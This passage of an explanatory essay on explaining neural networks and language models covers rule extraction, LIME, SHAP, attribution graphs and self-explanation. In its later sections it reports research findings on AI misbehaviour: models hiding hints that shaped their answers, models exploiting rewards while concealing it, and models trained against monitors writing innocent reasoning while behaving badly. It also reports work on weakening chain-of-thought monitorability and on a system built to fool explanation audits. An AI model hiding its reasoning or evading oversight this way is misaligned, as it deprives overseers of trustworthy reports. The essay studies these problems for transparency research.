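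*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many versions of this story, and they contradict one another on almost every detail. In some, the sun shines on the tanks instead, the network has to tell American tanks from Russian ones, or the photographs differ only in how someone developed the film. One person recalled that the version they heard in 1984 was about pigeons. None leads back to a report of the experiment. The earliest printed version in the collection is from a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who called it a "legend". Hubert Dreyfus repeated the story in a book that year without calling it a legend.

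The US Army did sponsor research of this kind. Laveen Kanal recalled working on a layered network at Philco-Ford in 1962 and 1963, for a project to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. According to Kanal, it worked well enough for the Army agency to classify the final reports, but the promised funding then went to a different technology. An early report on the research describes a way to remove differences in overall brightness from the photographs. A network given the processed photographs could hardly have sorted them by how sunny they were.

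The computer scientist Edward Fredkin later claimed to be the source of the story. In an email reproduced in *machine learning and unintended consequences*, he describes a talk in Los Angeles, about fifty years earlier, on a network that detected tanks. He stood up afterwards and suggested that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. The email does not mention anyone checking this. People may have repeated the suggestion until it was accepted as fact, as *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* proposes, but it is not certain that the talk was about Kanal's project. A classified report could also contain evidence of a real failure. Still, Jeff Kaufman's *Detecting Tanks* points out that nobody who worked on such a project has come forward to say what happened, although the story is widely known.

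Some writers have used the story as evidence for premise 3. Linda Null and Julie Lobur told it as fact in a textbook and concluded that nobody can understand how a network with more than 10 to 20 neurons reaches its results. The story would not support this even if it were true, because somebody in it works out what the network learned. They also discover the fault by testing the network on new photographs, without any explanation from the network.

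Similar mistakes have certainly happened, and not only in neural networks. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* cites a 2019 study by Lapuschkin and colleagues in which a program using an older statistical method recognised horses by the copyright watermark on their photographs. The study's neural network relied on the horses themselves, but it may have recognised aeroplanes by the sky behind them.

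## Faithfulness: explaining a network with a second method

MYCIN explained its conclusions by translating the rules it ran into English. A neural network has no such rules, so explaining its output requires a second method that examines the network. Even when the network is right, that method may give a wrong explanation, either by including facts that had no effect on the output or by leaving out the fact that decided it.

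An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reports what produced the output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, illustrate the difference with an imagined program that highlights words to explain a network's answers about a text. The program highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlighting would have nothing to do with how the network reached its answers. Asking people whether an explanation looks faithful is no better as a test, because anyone who could tell would already understand the network.

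Jacovi and Goldberg also think demanding perfect faithfulness is a mistake. An explanation simpler than the network leaves something out, so it will not match the network on some inputs. They want researchers to measure how faithful a method is, and for which networks and inputs. A bank, for instance, needs to know how often its explanations are faithful.

### Gallant's rules without a rule base

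In the 1980s Stephen Gallant, at Northeastern University, built an expert system called MACIE whose knowledge base was a small neural network. Like MYCIN, it asked users for missing facts and justified its conclusions with IF-THEN rules. The knowledge base contained no such rules, which Gallant finds "amusing" in *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy* (1987).

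One of Gallant's examples has three possible conclusions, G1 to G3, and three inputs, V1 to V3. An input is +1 if true and −1 if false. For each conclusion, the network multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results to a constant. It then chooses the conclusion with the highest sum.

| Conclusion | Constant | Weight of V1 | Weight of V2 | Weight of V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
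| G2 | −2 | 2 | −1 | −5 |
| G3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | −4 |

Suppose the user knows only that V2 is true. Without the unknown inputs, the sums for G1, G2 and G3 are 1, −3 and 4. MACIE can already rule out G2, because G3's sum is 7 higher and V1 and V3 can change that gap by at most 2. It then asks the user for V3. If V3 is true, the sums become 6, −8 and 0. V1 can change the gap between G1 and G3 by only 1, so the conclusion is G1 whatever V1 is.

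Working through all eight combinations of inputs shows that these rules describe the network completely:

- IF V3 is true, THEN G1.
- IF V3 is false and V2 is true, THEN G3.
- IF V3 and V2 are both false, THEN G2.

V1 never affects the conclusion, which is not obvious from its weights of 2, 2 and 3. The rules are perfectly faithful to the network's behaviour and easier to read than the twelve numbers in the table.

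Gallant's patent *Matrix controlled expert system producible from examples* adds units between the inputs and the final conclusions. In its fictional medical example, one unit uses a patient's white cell count, tough skin and red rash to diagnose "poblanocosis", and the diagnosis then helps determine which drug to give. A doctor could question the choice of drug and then the diagnosis behind it. This works because a person named the disease in advance and the training examples included the right diagnosis for each patient, whereas nobody chooses what the hidden units of an ordinary modern network stand for.

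Rules can bypass hidden units by linking the inputs directly to the output. Craven (1996) points out in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* that a finite set of rules can exactly describe any network that sorts yes-or-no inputs into fixed classes, because the number of possible inputs is finite. Finding the rules is difficult because each input can appear in a rule as true, appear as false or be absent, so 20 inputs allow about 3.5 billion combinations of conditions. Gallant later developed a method that tests candidate rules on networks with hidden units and accepts only valid ones. However, it treats the hidden units as if they varied independently, so it can reject a short, valid rule and return a longer one with needless conditions.

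### A short tree or an accurate one

By 1995 there were enough of these methods for Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) to review them in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*. They warned that networks might never realise their full potential without some ability to explain their outputs.

Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, gave up on exact rules in return for short ones. Their program, TREPAN, builds a decision tree that imitates a network:

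1. It runs the training examples through the network and records the network's answers, including the wrong ones.
2. It finds the question that best separates those answers. A question can combine several conditions, for example by asking whether at least two of three are true.
3. If too few training examples reach a branch, it makes up new ones and runs them through the network as well.
4. It next extends the branch where more questions could do most to improve the tree's agreement with the network, and it stops at a size limit, which was 15 questions in the tests.

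Craven and Shavlik tried TREPAN on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where copying of a gene begins), recognising DNA that codes for proteins, and classifying members of Congress by their votes. The "ordinary tree" in the table comes from C4.5, a standard program that learns from the data without a network.

| Task | Network's accuracy | Ordinary tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's agreement with network |
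|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were short. For protein-coding DNA, they had 10 questions on average, while the ordinary tree had 155. A higher size limit would allow closer agreement with the network, but Craven and Shavlik warn that some networks may need very large trees, which people would find as hard to follow as a long list of rules.

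The agreement figures also do not separate disagreements over the network's errors from disagreements over its correct answers. On the promoter task, the tree disagreed with the network in 14.3 per cent of cases. There were only two possible answers, so in each of these cases one was right and the other wrong. The tree's overall accuracy was 3 points lower, so it must have been wrong where the network was right in about 8.65 per cent of cases and right where the network was wrong in about 5.65 per cent. The network was wrong in only 9.4 per cent of cases, so the tree failed to reproduce about 60 per cent of the network's errors, compared with about 10 per cent of its correct answers.

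A biologist using that tree to find out why the network made a mistake would usually get an explanation for an answer the network didn't give. The heart disease tree does much better by the same calculation, reproducing about nine-tenths of the network's errors. *NN2Rules* (2022), a later rule-extraction paper, measures agreement on a network's errors separately because people often use explanations for debugging.

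Even perfect agreement would show only that the tree and the network give the same answers. If customers who miss payments nearly always have overdrafts too, the tree could test for overdrafts while the network relied on missed payments. TREPAN reduces this risk somewhat by drawing each fact separately when it makes up examples, which creates customers with one problem and not the other.

According to *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks* (2025), older rule-extraction methods scale poorly to deep networks, and newer ones often explain individual cases instead.

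### LIME and Shapley scores

Explaining a single case is easier because the explanation has to match the network only for that case and others like it. The usual result is an attribution, a score for each input that says how much it contributed to the output. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced one of the best-known methods, LIME. To explain how a network classified an email, LIME does the following:

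1. It makes thousands of variants of the email by deleting words at random.
2. It runs each variant through the network.
3. It gives more weight to the variants that most resemble the original.
4. It fits a simple formula to the results, which adds up a score for each word still present. The formula may use only a few words, for example ten.

For photographs, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words. It needs no access to the weights and works on any kind of classifier.

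LIME can find real faults. Ribeiro and colleagues used an older statistical method to train a program to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity. The program was right 94 per cent of the time on test messages from the same collection, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host" from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. The program's accuracy fell to 57 per cent on web pages from elsewhere.

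To measure faithfulness, Ribeiro and colleagues used models simple enough for them to know which words mattered. LIME found more than 90 per cent of those words on average. This is a proper test because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the explanations, but each model used at most ten words per case. The same test can't be run on a large network, because nobody knows which of its inputs matter.

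LIME's scores for the same network also depend on its settings. The three-unit network that replaced MYCIN's Rule 009, for example, outputs 0.8 if an organism is gram-negative and a coccus, and 0 otherwise. Removing one fact, the other, both or neither gives four variants of a gram-negative coccus. If LIME weights the variants equally, each fact scores 0.4. If it gives almost no weight to the variant with neither fact, because that one is least like the original, both scores approach 0.8. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) reports several sources of uncertainty in LIME's explanations that users should not overlook.

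Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, replaced such choices with a formula from game theory. Lloyd Shapley had devised it in the 1950s to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. Their method, SHAP, treats the facts as the team and the output as the winnings. It starts from a baseline in which every fact is missing, adds the facts one at a time, and records how much each changes the output. The order can matter, so a fact's score is its average effect over all possible orders:

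```
score of fact i = sum, over every set S of the other facts, of
    |S|! * (n - |S| - 1)! / n!  *  [f(S and i) - f(S)]
```

Here n is the number of facts, |S| is the number of facts in the set S, and f(S) is the output when only the facts in S are present. The fraction with factorials is the share of orderings of the facts in which exactly the facts in S come before fact i.

In the three-unit network, with both facts present and a baseline of zero for each, "gram-negative" and "coccus" can be added in two orders. In either order, the first fact adds 0 and the second adds 0.8, so each fact's average is (0 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.4.

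In a network that computes 0.4x1 + 0.4x2, each fact adds 0.4 in either order, so the scores are again 0.4 and 0.4. A network that gives 0.8 if at least one of the facts holds also has scores of 0.4 and 0.4, because whichever fact comes first adds 0.8 and the other adds nothing, so each fact averages 0.4 over the two orders.

| Network's rule | Score of each fact | Output with both facts | Output with one fact removed |
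|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 if both facts hold | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.4 for each fact | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 if at least one fact holds | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A doctor who suspects that the laboratory botched the Gram stain needs to know which row applies, because without the stain the conclusion could lose all its support, half of it or none. The scores are identical in all three cases, so the doctor can't tell from them which one applies. The scores are still correct, and Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley's method of dividing the output among the facts meets three reasonable conditions: the scores add up to the difference from the baseline, a missing fact scores zero, and a fact's score never falls when a change to the network leaves that fact's contribution the same or larger in every combination.

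The last row does show an advantage of Shapley scores over Debrief's method. Removing facts one at a time would make it seem that neither fact matters, whereas Shapley scores account for every combination of facts. However, 20 facts have more than a million combinations. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that exact calculation is impractical in general, so SHAP uses approximations that assume the facts are independent and the model is linear.

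The choice of baseline can reverse the sign of a score. In the bank's single-unit network, years in the same job had a weight of −0.3, and the applicant had three. Measured against a baseline of zero years, they contribute −0.9, which counts against refusal. SHAP normally uses the average applicant as its baseline. If that average is five years, the contribution is −0.3 × (3 − 5) = +0.6, which counts towards refusal. A letter that told the applicant only that "years in job" had hurt the application would omit the comparison with the average applicant.

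### How attribution methods failed their tests

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues published a simple test for methods that explain an image network's output by highlighting the pixels that mattered. They replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer. This changes what the network computes, so a faithful map of the important pixels should change too. Some maps did change, but those from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, stayed much the same and resembled the output of an edge detector. Such a map can look convincing because people would expect a network that recognises birds to use the bird's edges.

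However, Alexander Binder and colleagues showed in 2023 that uninformative maps can easily score well on this test. They also found that units with strong signals tend to keep their influence after the layers above them are randomised, so even a faithful map should not change completely. The test is better for ruling out bad methods than for choosing among the rest.

A company can also build a system that makes LIME and SHAP give misleading explanations. Both methods run variants of a case through the system, and many of these variants are unrealistic, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience. In 2020 Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues built a system that detected such variants. It judged real people by race alone but used a harmless fact to judge the variants, so LIME reported the harmless fact as the most important one. The trick worked less consistently on SHAP. An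 auditor who changed only the race in real people's records would probably have caught it, because the system would have treated most of the altered records as real.

In 2024, Blair Bilodeau and colleagues published a more general result about methods, such as SHAP, that meet two conditions. The scores must add up to the difference from the baseline, and when two networks are added together, the scores for the combined network must be the sum of the scores for each. For networks flexible enough to compute a wide range of functions, they proved that someone who sees only the scores may do no better than random guessing at predicting how the output would respond to a change in one fact. The table of three networks with identical scores is a small example of this problem.

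The theorem shows that these methods can fail, but not how often they do. Jacovi and Goldberg had already complained that researchers kept disproving methods by counterexample, when people need a measure of how far to rely on them. Bilodeau and colleagues advise deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the network repeatedly on suitably altered cases. Debrief did this in the early 1990s. The doctor who doubts the Gram stain would learn more from one extra run without that fact than from any set of scores.

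### Readable models instead of explanations

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use readable ones instead. Rudin reasoned that an explanation that matched the model in every case would make the original model unnecessary, while any other explanation would sometimes be wrong without the user being able to tell when.

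One of Rudin's examples is a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years. Its only rules are to predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, a secret commercial score that American courts have used. Anyone who reads the rules can see that they treat young men more harshly than young women, and can object. But the example doesn't show how readable models compare with neural networks, because COMPAS is not known to be a neural network.

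In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, ordinary trees were between 3 and 13.5 percentage points less accurate than the networks, while TREPAN's trees were only 1.4 to 3 points less accurate. A hospital could train a network, extract a tree from it and use only the tree from then on. The tree would then be a perfectly faithful explanation, because it would be the model making the predictions. For heart disease, it would misdiagnose about 27 more patients per 1,000 than the network would.

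Newer readable models often lose less accuracy than that. The additive model in the pneumonia study closed most of the gap between logistic regression and the old network. In 2025 Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared seven additive models with seven common machine-learning methods on 20 sets of tabular data, the kind that fits in a spreadsheet, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. Rudin's proposal is therefore a good one for loans and many medical risk scores, and a bank that prefers an opaque model should have to show what its customers gain from it.

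Rudin's proposal is much less useful when the input is a photograph, a recording or ordinary text. In a photograph, a model first has to find things such as wheels or faces, and neural networks do this far better than any set of readable rules. Rudin's group has built image networks that justify a classification by pointing to similar parts of training pictures. But in 2021 Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed that such a network could treat two image patches as similar when people saw no resemblance. This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs testing like any other. No readable model comes close to a large language model at writing or programming. The proposal also can't help someone investigate a decision that an opaque system has already made.

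### Attribution graphs inside language models

All the methods so far except Gallant's largely ignore what happens inside the network. Other researchers try to find out how the network gets from input to output. In March 2025 Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, published a method that draws an "attribution graph" of the steps by which a model arrives at its next word.

The units of a language model are a poor starting point for an explanation, because one unit usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts. Anthropic's researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate parts of the model using far more units, with only a few active at a time. These units, called features, are often easier to interpret. One might be active mainly when the text is about Texas. *WASD* (2026) describes the result as a replacement model in which a unit often represents a single concept.

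For a given prompt, the graph links the input words, the active features and the possible outputs. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) gives the strength of a link as the activity of the earlier feature multiplied by its influence on the later one. For example, an activity of 2 and an influence of 0.3 give a strength of 0.6. The software then removes weak links, and a person sorts related features into groups and labels them.

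In Anthropic's best-known example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas leading to features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The prompt did not mention Texas, so Texas was an intermediate conclusion, comparable to MYCIN's finding that an organism belonged to a certain family. The graph also showed a weaker direct link from Dallas to Austin.

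The graph describes the replacement model, so it could be wrong about Claude. To check it, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and put in California features taken from another prompt. The model's answer changed to "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence than a plausible label, because it shows that the model used this intermediate step to choose its answer. The test uses Debrief's method again, but changes a representation inside the network instead of a fact in the input. With it, the researchers could answer the kind of follow-up question that a bank with an ordinary loan network could not.

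Anthropic's researchers said the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they had tried, and the examples they published were among these successes. The best replacement for a smaller model chose the same next word as the original only about half the time. For each prompt, the method makes up the difference with correction terms, which appear in the graph as errors that nobody can interpret. The graphs also don't explain why the model draws on particular earlier words at each point, which is sometimes what needs explaining. Analyzing a prompt of a few dozen words could take a person several hours.

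Work in 2026 has concentrated on reducing this labour. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave a language model descriptions of the features and had it group the features. On questions about capitals like the one about Dallas, it found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts. They then automatically annotated 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia text and used another language model to select the ones worth examining by hand.

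The 97 per cent is impressive, but it is not comparable with Anthropic's figure of a quarter, because Patel and colleagues chose a task in which they knew what the intermediate step should be. Someone investigating an unexpected answer does not know what to look for, and a language model that writes labels may supply a tidy story that the graph does not support. By automated measures, the language model's groups were as interpretable as those made by people, but this kind of interpretability is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

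*DifFRACT* (2026) extends attribution graphs to FLUX.1, an image-generating network, and checks 86 graphs against the original network. Even after the software had removed the less important parts, the median graph had 310 nodes for a feature in the image-processing part of the network and 493 for one in the text-processing part. A specialist can search a graph of that size for a suspected fault, but few other people could read it as an explanation.

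Checking also takes a lot of computation. *ADAG* (2026) recounts that researchers first mapped the insides of language models by intervening on one component after another, and then switched to less demanding estimates for this reason. A graph built from such estimates is best treated as a set of hypotheses, and its important links still need to be tested with an intervention like the one with California.

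For now these are explanations for researchers. Drawing a graph requires the model's weights, a trained replacement model, and someone who can tell a meaningful feature from a misleading one. Anthropic has Claude's weights, but its customers do not. A researcher who finds a fault this way can correct the model for everybody, much as Gorry's specialists could correct a program once they saw its steps. A loan officer with a customer waiting can use a short list of scores or, better, a statement of what would have changed the decision. To believe an automatically labelled graph, the officer would have to trust the replacement model and the program that wrote the labels without being able to check either.

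## Self-explanation by language models

A loan officer who cannot read an attribution graph can still ask a language model why it refused a loan. The model will explain in clear English and answer follow-up questions. This appears to make premise 3 false, although the explanation may not accurately describe how the model reached its decision.

People treat several kinds of text from a language model as an account of its output. If a user asks how the model got an answer, it writes an explanation after the fact. Many recent models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning before the answer. Researchers have also asked models to report on their internal states, such as which concept is active in the network at that moment.

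A language model generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text. It computes which word is likely to come next, adds a word, and repeats with the longer text. When a doctor typed WHY, MYCIN looked up its history tree. A language model has no such tree, but it does have the conversation so far and the internal values it stored while processing that conversation. Later words can draw on those values, so a true report is possible in principle.

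Training does little to make language models explain their own processes accurately. Models first learn to predict text that people wrote, including many explanations of how people do things. Developers then adjust them to produce answers that people or other programs rate highly. A rater can judge whether an explanation is clear and whether its facts are right, but can't see which of the model's billions of weights produced the answer. A false explanation of the model's own process will therefore get the same rating as a true one that reads equally well.

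### Explanations written after the answer

In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread that they had asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. It answered 95. When they asked how, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, "carried the 1", and then added the tens.

An attribution graph of the same answer showed a different method. Some features computed a rough sum, near 92. Others computed only the last digit, which is 5 when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. A number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the model did not need to carry a digit. The researchers confirmed the role of the last-digit features in another text, where the same features helped predict the year in a citation. When they swapped in the features for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

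They think the mismatch arose because the model learned the two skills separately. It learned to add through weight adjustments that nobody designed, and it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, which generally describe carrying the one.

An explanation after the fact can also be right. The same researchers described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under the ribs, and asked the model which other symptom a doctor should ask about. It chose visual disturbances, then explained that the case suggested pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for pre-eclampsia were active before the model had written the word. When the researchers suppressed them, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, a common symptom of bile-duct and gallbladder disease. Pre-eclampsia was therefore a real cause of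 the original answer, as the model had explained. But a doctor comparing this explanation with the one about carrying the one could not have told which was true.

Some researchers have produced explanations of this kind on purpose. For *Rationalization*, a 2018 paper, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues recorded 12 people thinking aloud as they played Frogger, a video game about crossing a busy road. They then trained a network to produce similar remarks about a computer player's moves. The remarks had to suit the situation, but they did not have to reflect how the program chose its moves. They suited the situation in 69 to 80 per cent of tests, depending on the map. People found them more satisfying than simple announcements of the moves or printed numbers. The researchers called the remarks rationalizations, but chatbots' explanations reach users without that label.

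A model that criticises itself does not necessarily describe itself more accurately. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models guessed the ages of the people who had written various answers. The researchers then told each model the true ages and asked it to explain its reasoning. DeepSeek V4 used some form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more often than any other model. Stereotypes also influenced its guesses more than those of any other model.

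### Reasoning written before the answer

A chain of thought is more likely to help cause an answer than an explanation written afterward, because it comes before the answer. Every word the model writes becomes part of the text from which it computes the next one.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a right-angled triangle whose short sides are 5 and 12 cm. Asked for the perimeter, a typical model writes that 25 + 144 = 169, that the long side is therefore 13 cm, and that the three sides add up to 30 cm. If the model could not have found the 13 without writing those steps, then it used them to compute the answer, as a person with a pencil would. However, the model might have had the answer before it wrote anything, or used a fact it never wrote down.

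Researchers test whether the steps affect the answer by editing them. In an example that Barez and colleagues take from Tamera Lanham and others, a model explains that the square root of 144 is 12 because 12 × 12 = 144. With that step deleted, the model still answers 12. The model may not have used the step, or it may have had several ways to reach the answer and used another when the step was deleted. Debrief had the same weakness when either of two facts was enough to permit an attack.

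Sometimes a model's written reasoning is visibly incomplete. For example, a model may write that the long side of a triangle is 16 cm, then a few lines later add 13 to the other sides without correcting the earlier figure. The answer of 30 is right, but it does not follow from the written steps.

Barez and colleagues think such gaps will persist, because a network does many things at once while a text can describe only one line of reasoning. To divide 24 by 3, a model may recall the answer and calculate it at the same time. They concede that much of the evidence for this comes from small models.

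### Hints that models used and did not mention

To look for omissions, researchers use a version of Debrief's test. They add one fact to a question, see whether the answer changes, and then check whether the model's reasoning mentions that fact.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions as worked examples, with the options rearranged so that the right answer always had the same letter. The models then often chose that letter for a new question, even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent on one set of tasks. Barez and colleagues recount that the models wrote detailed reasoning to support the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

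*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, published in 2025 by Yanda Chen and others at Anthropic, examined models trained to reason at length. The researchers asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. When the model switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so longer reasoning is not necessarily more open about what influenced the answer.

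In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions, first without a hint and then with several kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. With hints given in words, the models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, about a third of the runs. Young then measured in two ways how often the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

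| Hint | Acknowledged, according to one AI judge | Acknowledged, according to a keyword search and a panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's data labels give this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer by breaking into the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |
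| All of these hints | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The keyword search accepted any mention of the hint, and a panel of three other models judged only the cases where the search found nothing. The difference was large for the professor because the reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor, but in almost half of the cases the judge did not think it presented the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. A model can note that an expert favours C, work through the problem, arrive at C, and leave the impression that it would have done so anyway. A doctor who mentions a suspected diagnosis when asking a model for a second opinion gives it a similar hint.

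By the judge's count, the rate for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, and larger models were not reliably better. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, nearly twice what Chen's group had found. Young's hints were more explicit, which may explain part of the difference. The judge may also have been more lenient, and the model may have changed. None of these figures measures how often models report their reasons accurately. A model can switch to the hinted answer by chance, in which case it has no use of the hint to acknowledge, and reasoning that omits a hint may still be accurate about everything else. Barez and colleagues cite a warning that such tests can overstate the problem.

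Even so, the omissions are common enough to matter, and they are more common in the final answers, which are the part that most users read. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the models' chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers did. For one of the models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young suspects that the models suppress the admission. Some of the gap may instead arise because the models were told to select one option, and a short answer has little room for reasons. Whatever the cause, a user who receives only the final answer will usually learn nothing about the hint.

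Training can make a model's stated reasoning more or less faithful. In one comparison that Barez and colleagues report, DeepSeek-R1, which its developers trained to reason, mentioned hints 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3. But when Chen's group rewarded models for answers they could get by exploiting a hint, the models learned to exploit it but mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time. When researchers instead trained on the reasoning itself, penalising models when it revealed bad behaviour, the models learned to write innocent reasoning and behave badly anyway.

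Many researchers nevertheless rely on chains of thought as explanations. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers on the subject, and 217 of them used a method or safety argument that works only if the written reasoning is faithful. Of the 35 papers on medical AI, 14 did so.

### Hard problems solved without written steps

The best argument for trusting a chain of thought is that the model could not have reached its answer without it. This argument weakened during 2026 because models got much better at solving problems without a chain of thought.

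The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests new models before their release. It measures what they can do without written steps by giving them mathematics problems and estimating how long a strong competition student would need for each. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the best of the earlier models could solve problems that would take the student about 6 minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take about 40 minutes.

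OpenAI researchers expect this to continue, with written reasoning revealing less as models become more intelligent. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) found that models reason better without written steps as they get better at predicting text, which is what the first stage of training teaches them. Some changes to the design of the network have the same effect. Later training can also give a model more control over what its chain of thought contains. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

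Written reasoning is still worth reading. In OpenAI's December 2025 study *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, people or programs looking for misbehaviour did substantially better in almost every test when they could read a model's chain of thought as well as its actions and answers. Longer reasoning tended to reveal more.

But a chain of thought is easier to use for detecting misbehaviour than for explaining a decision. One incriminating sentence can be enough reason to stop a model, even if the text omits other things, whereas a rejected loan applicant needs to know that it omits nothing important. There is no way to translate 40 minutes of competition mathematics into a measure of loan decisions, but a model can probably make many ordinary decisions without writing anything down. For those decisions, the chain of thought may play no part in reaching the answer, even though the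 model writes it first.

### Reports on internal states

A model could do better if it had some access to its own workings. This is hard to test by conversation, because models have read a great deal of human introspection and can imitate it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, got round the problem by changing a model's internal state and seeing whether its report changed too:

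1. Lindsey recorded the activity inside the model when it was about to respond to a request such as "Tell me about dust", and subtracted its average activity for other words. This left a pattern that stood for dust.
2. Lindsey told the model that someone might inject a thought into its network, and asked whether it noticed one.
3. While the model answered, Lindsey added the dust pattern to its internal activity.
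4. The trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought and identified it correctly, and did so before it had written the word itself. Otherwise it could have worked out the answer by reading its own text.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials when Lindsey injected the pattern at the best place and strength. In 100 trials with no injection, it never claimed to notice one. In one failed trial, with the pattern for "ocean" injected, the model denied noticing any thought and added that the ocean remained calm.

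In another of Lindsey's experiments, the researchers inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense. When asked about it, the model called the word an accident. If the researchers had also injected the pattern for "bread" at an earlier point, the model accepted the word as intended. This suggests that the model used its earlier internal state and did not just judge whether the word fit the text. The experiment also shows that a model can claim, in a sense sincerely, an intention that somebody else planted.

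In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) doubt that such results show introspection. They found that models could not reliably distinguish tampering with their internal states from changes to their input text, so the models may detect only that something is unusual. They also re-examined a test in which models had to predict labels based on their own internal activity. Simple programs given only the input text did just as well, so passing the test did not require access to the model's internal activity.

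Later work answers part of this. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) reports that when researchers changed a model's internal states but kept the visible text the same, the model's reports changed accordingly. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that signs of an injected concept can be present in the middle of a network but missing from its answer, and that better instructions raised accuracy to as high as 84 per cent. However, the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which models' judgements of whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. The survey calls the evidence mixed, which seems fair.

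None of these experiments comes close to producing the explanation the loan officer wants. A model that reports that "dust" is active has only named something in its network. To explain a refusal, it would have to report which of the many active things led to the refusal and how, which Claude could not do even for the sum of two small numbers.

### Whether human advisers do any better

One reply to this criticism is that people can't explain their own choices either. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which people were wrong about the causes of their choices. In one, shoppers picked the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. None gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that position had influenced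 them when the researchers suggested it.

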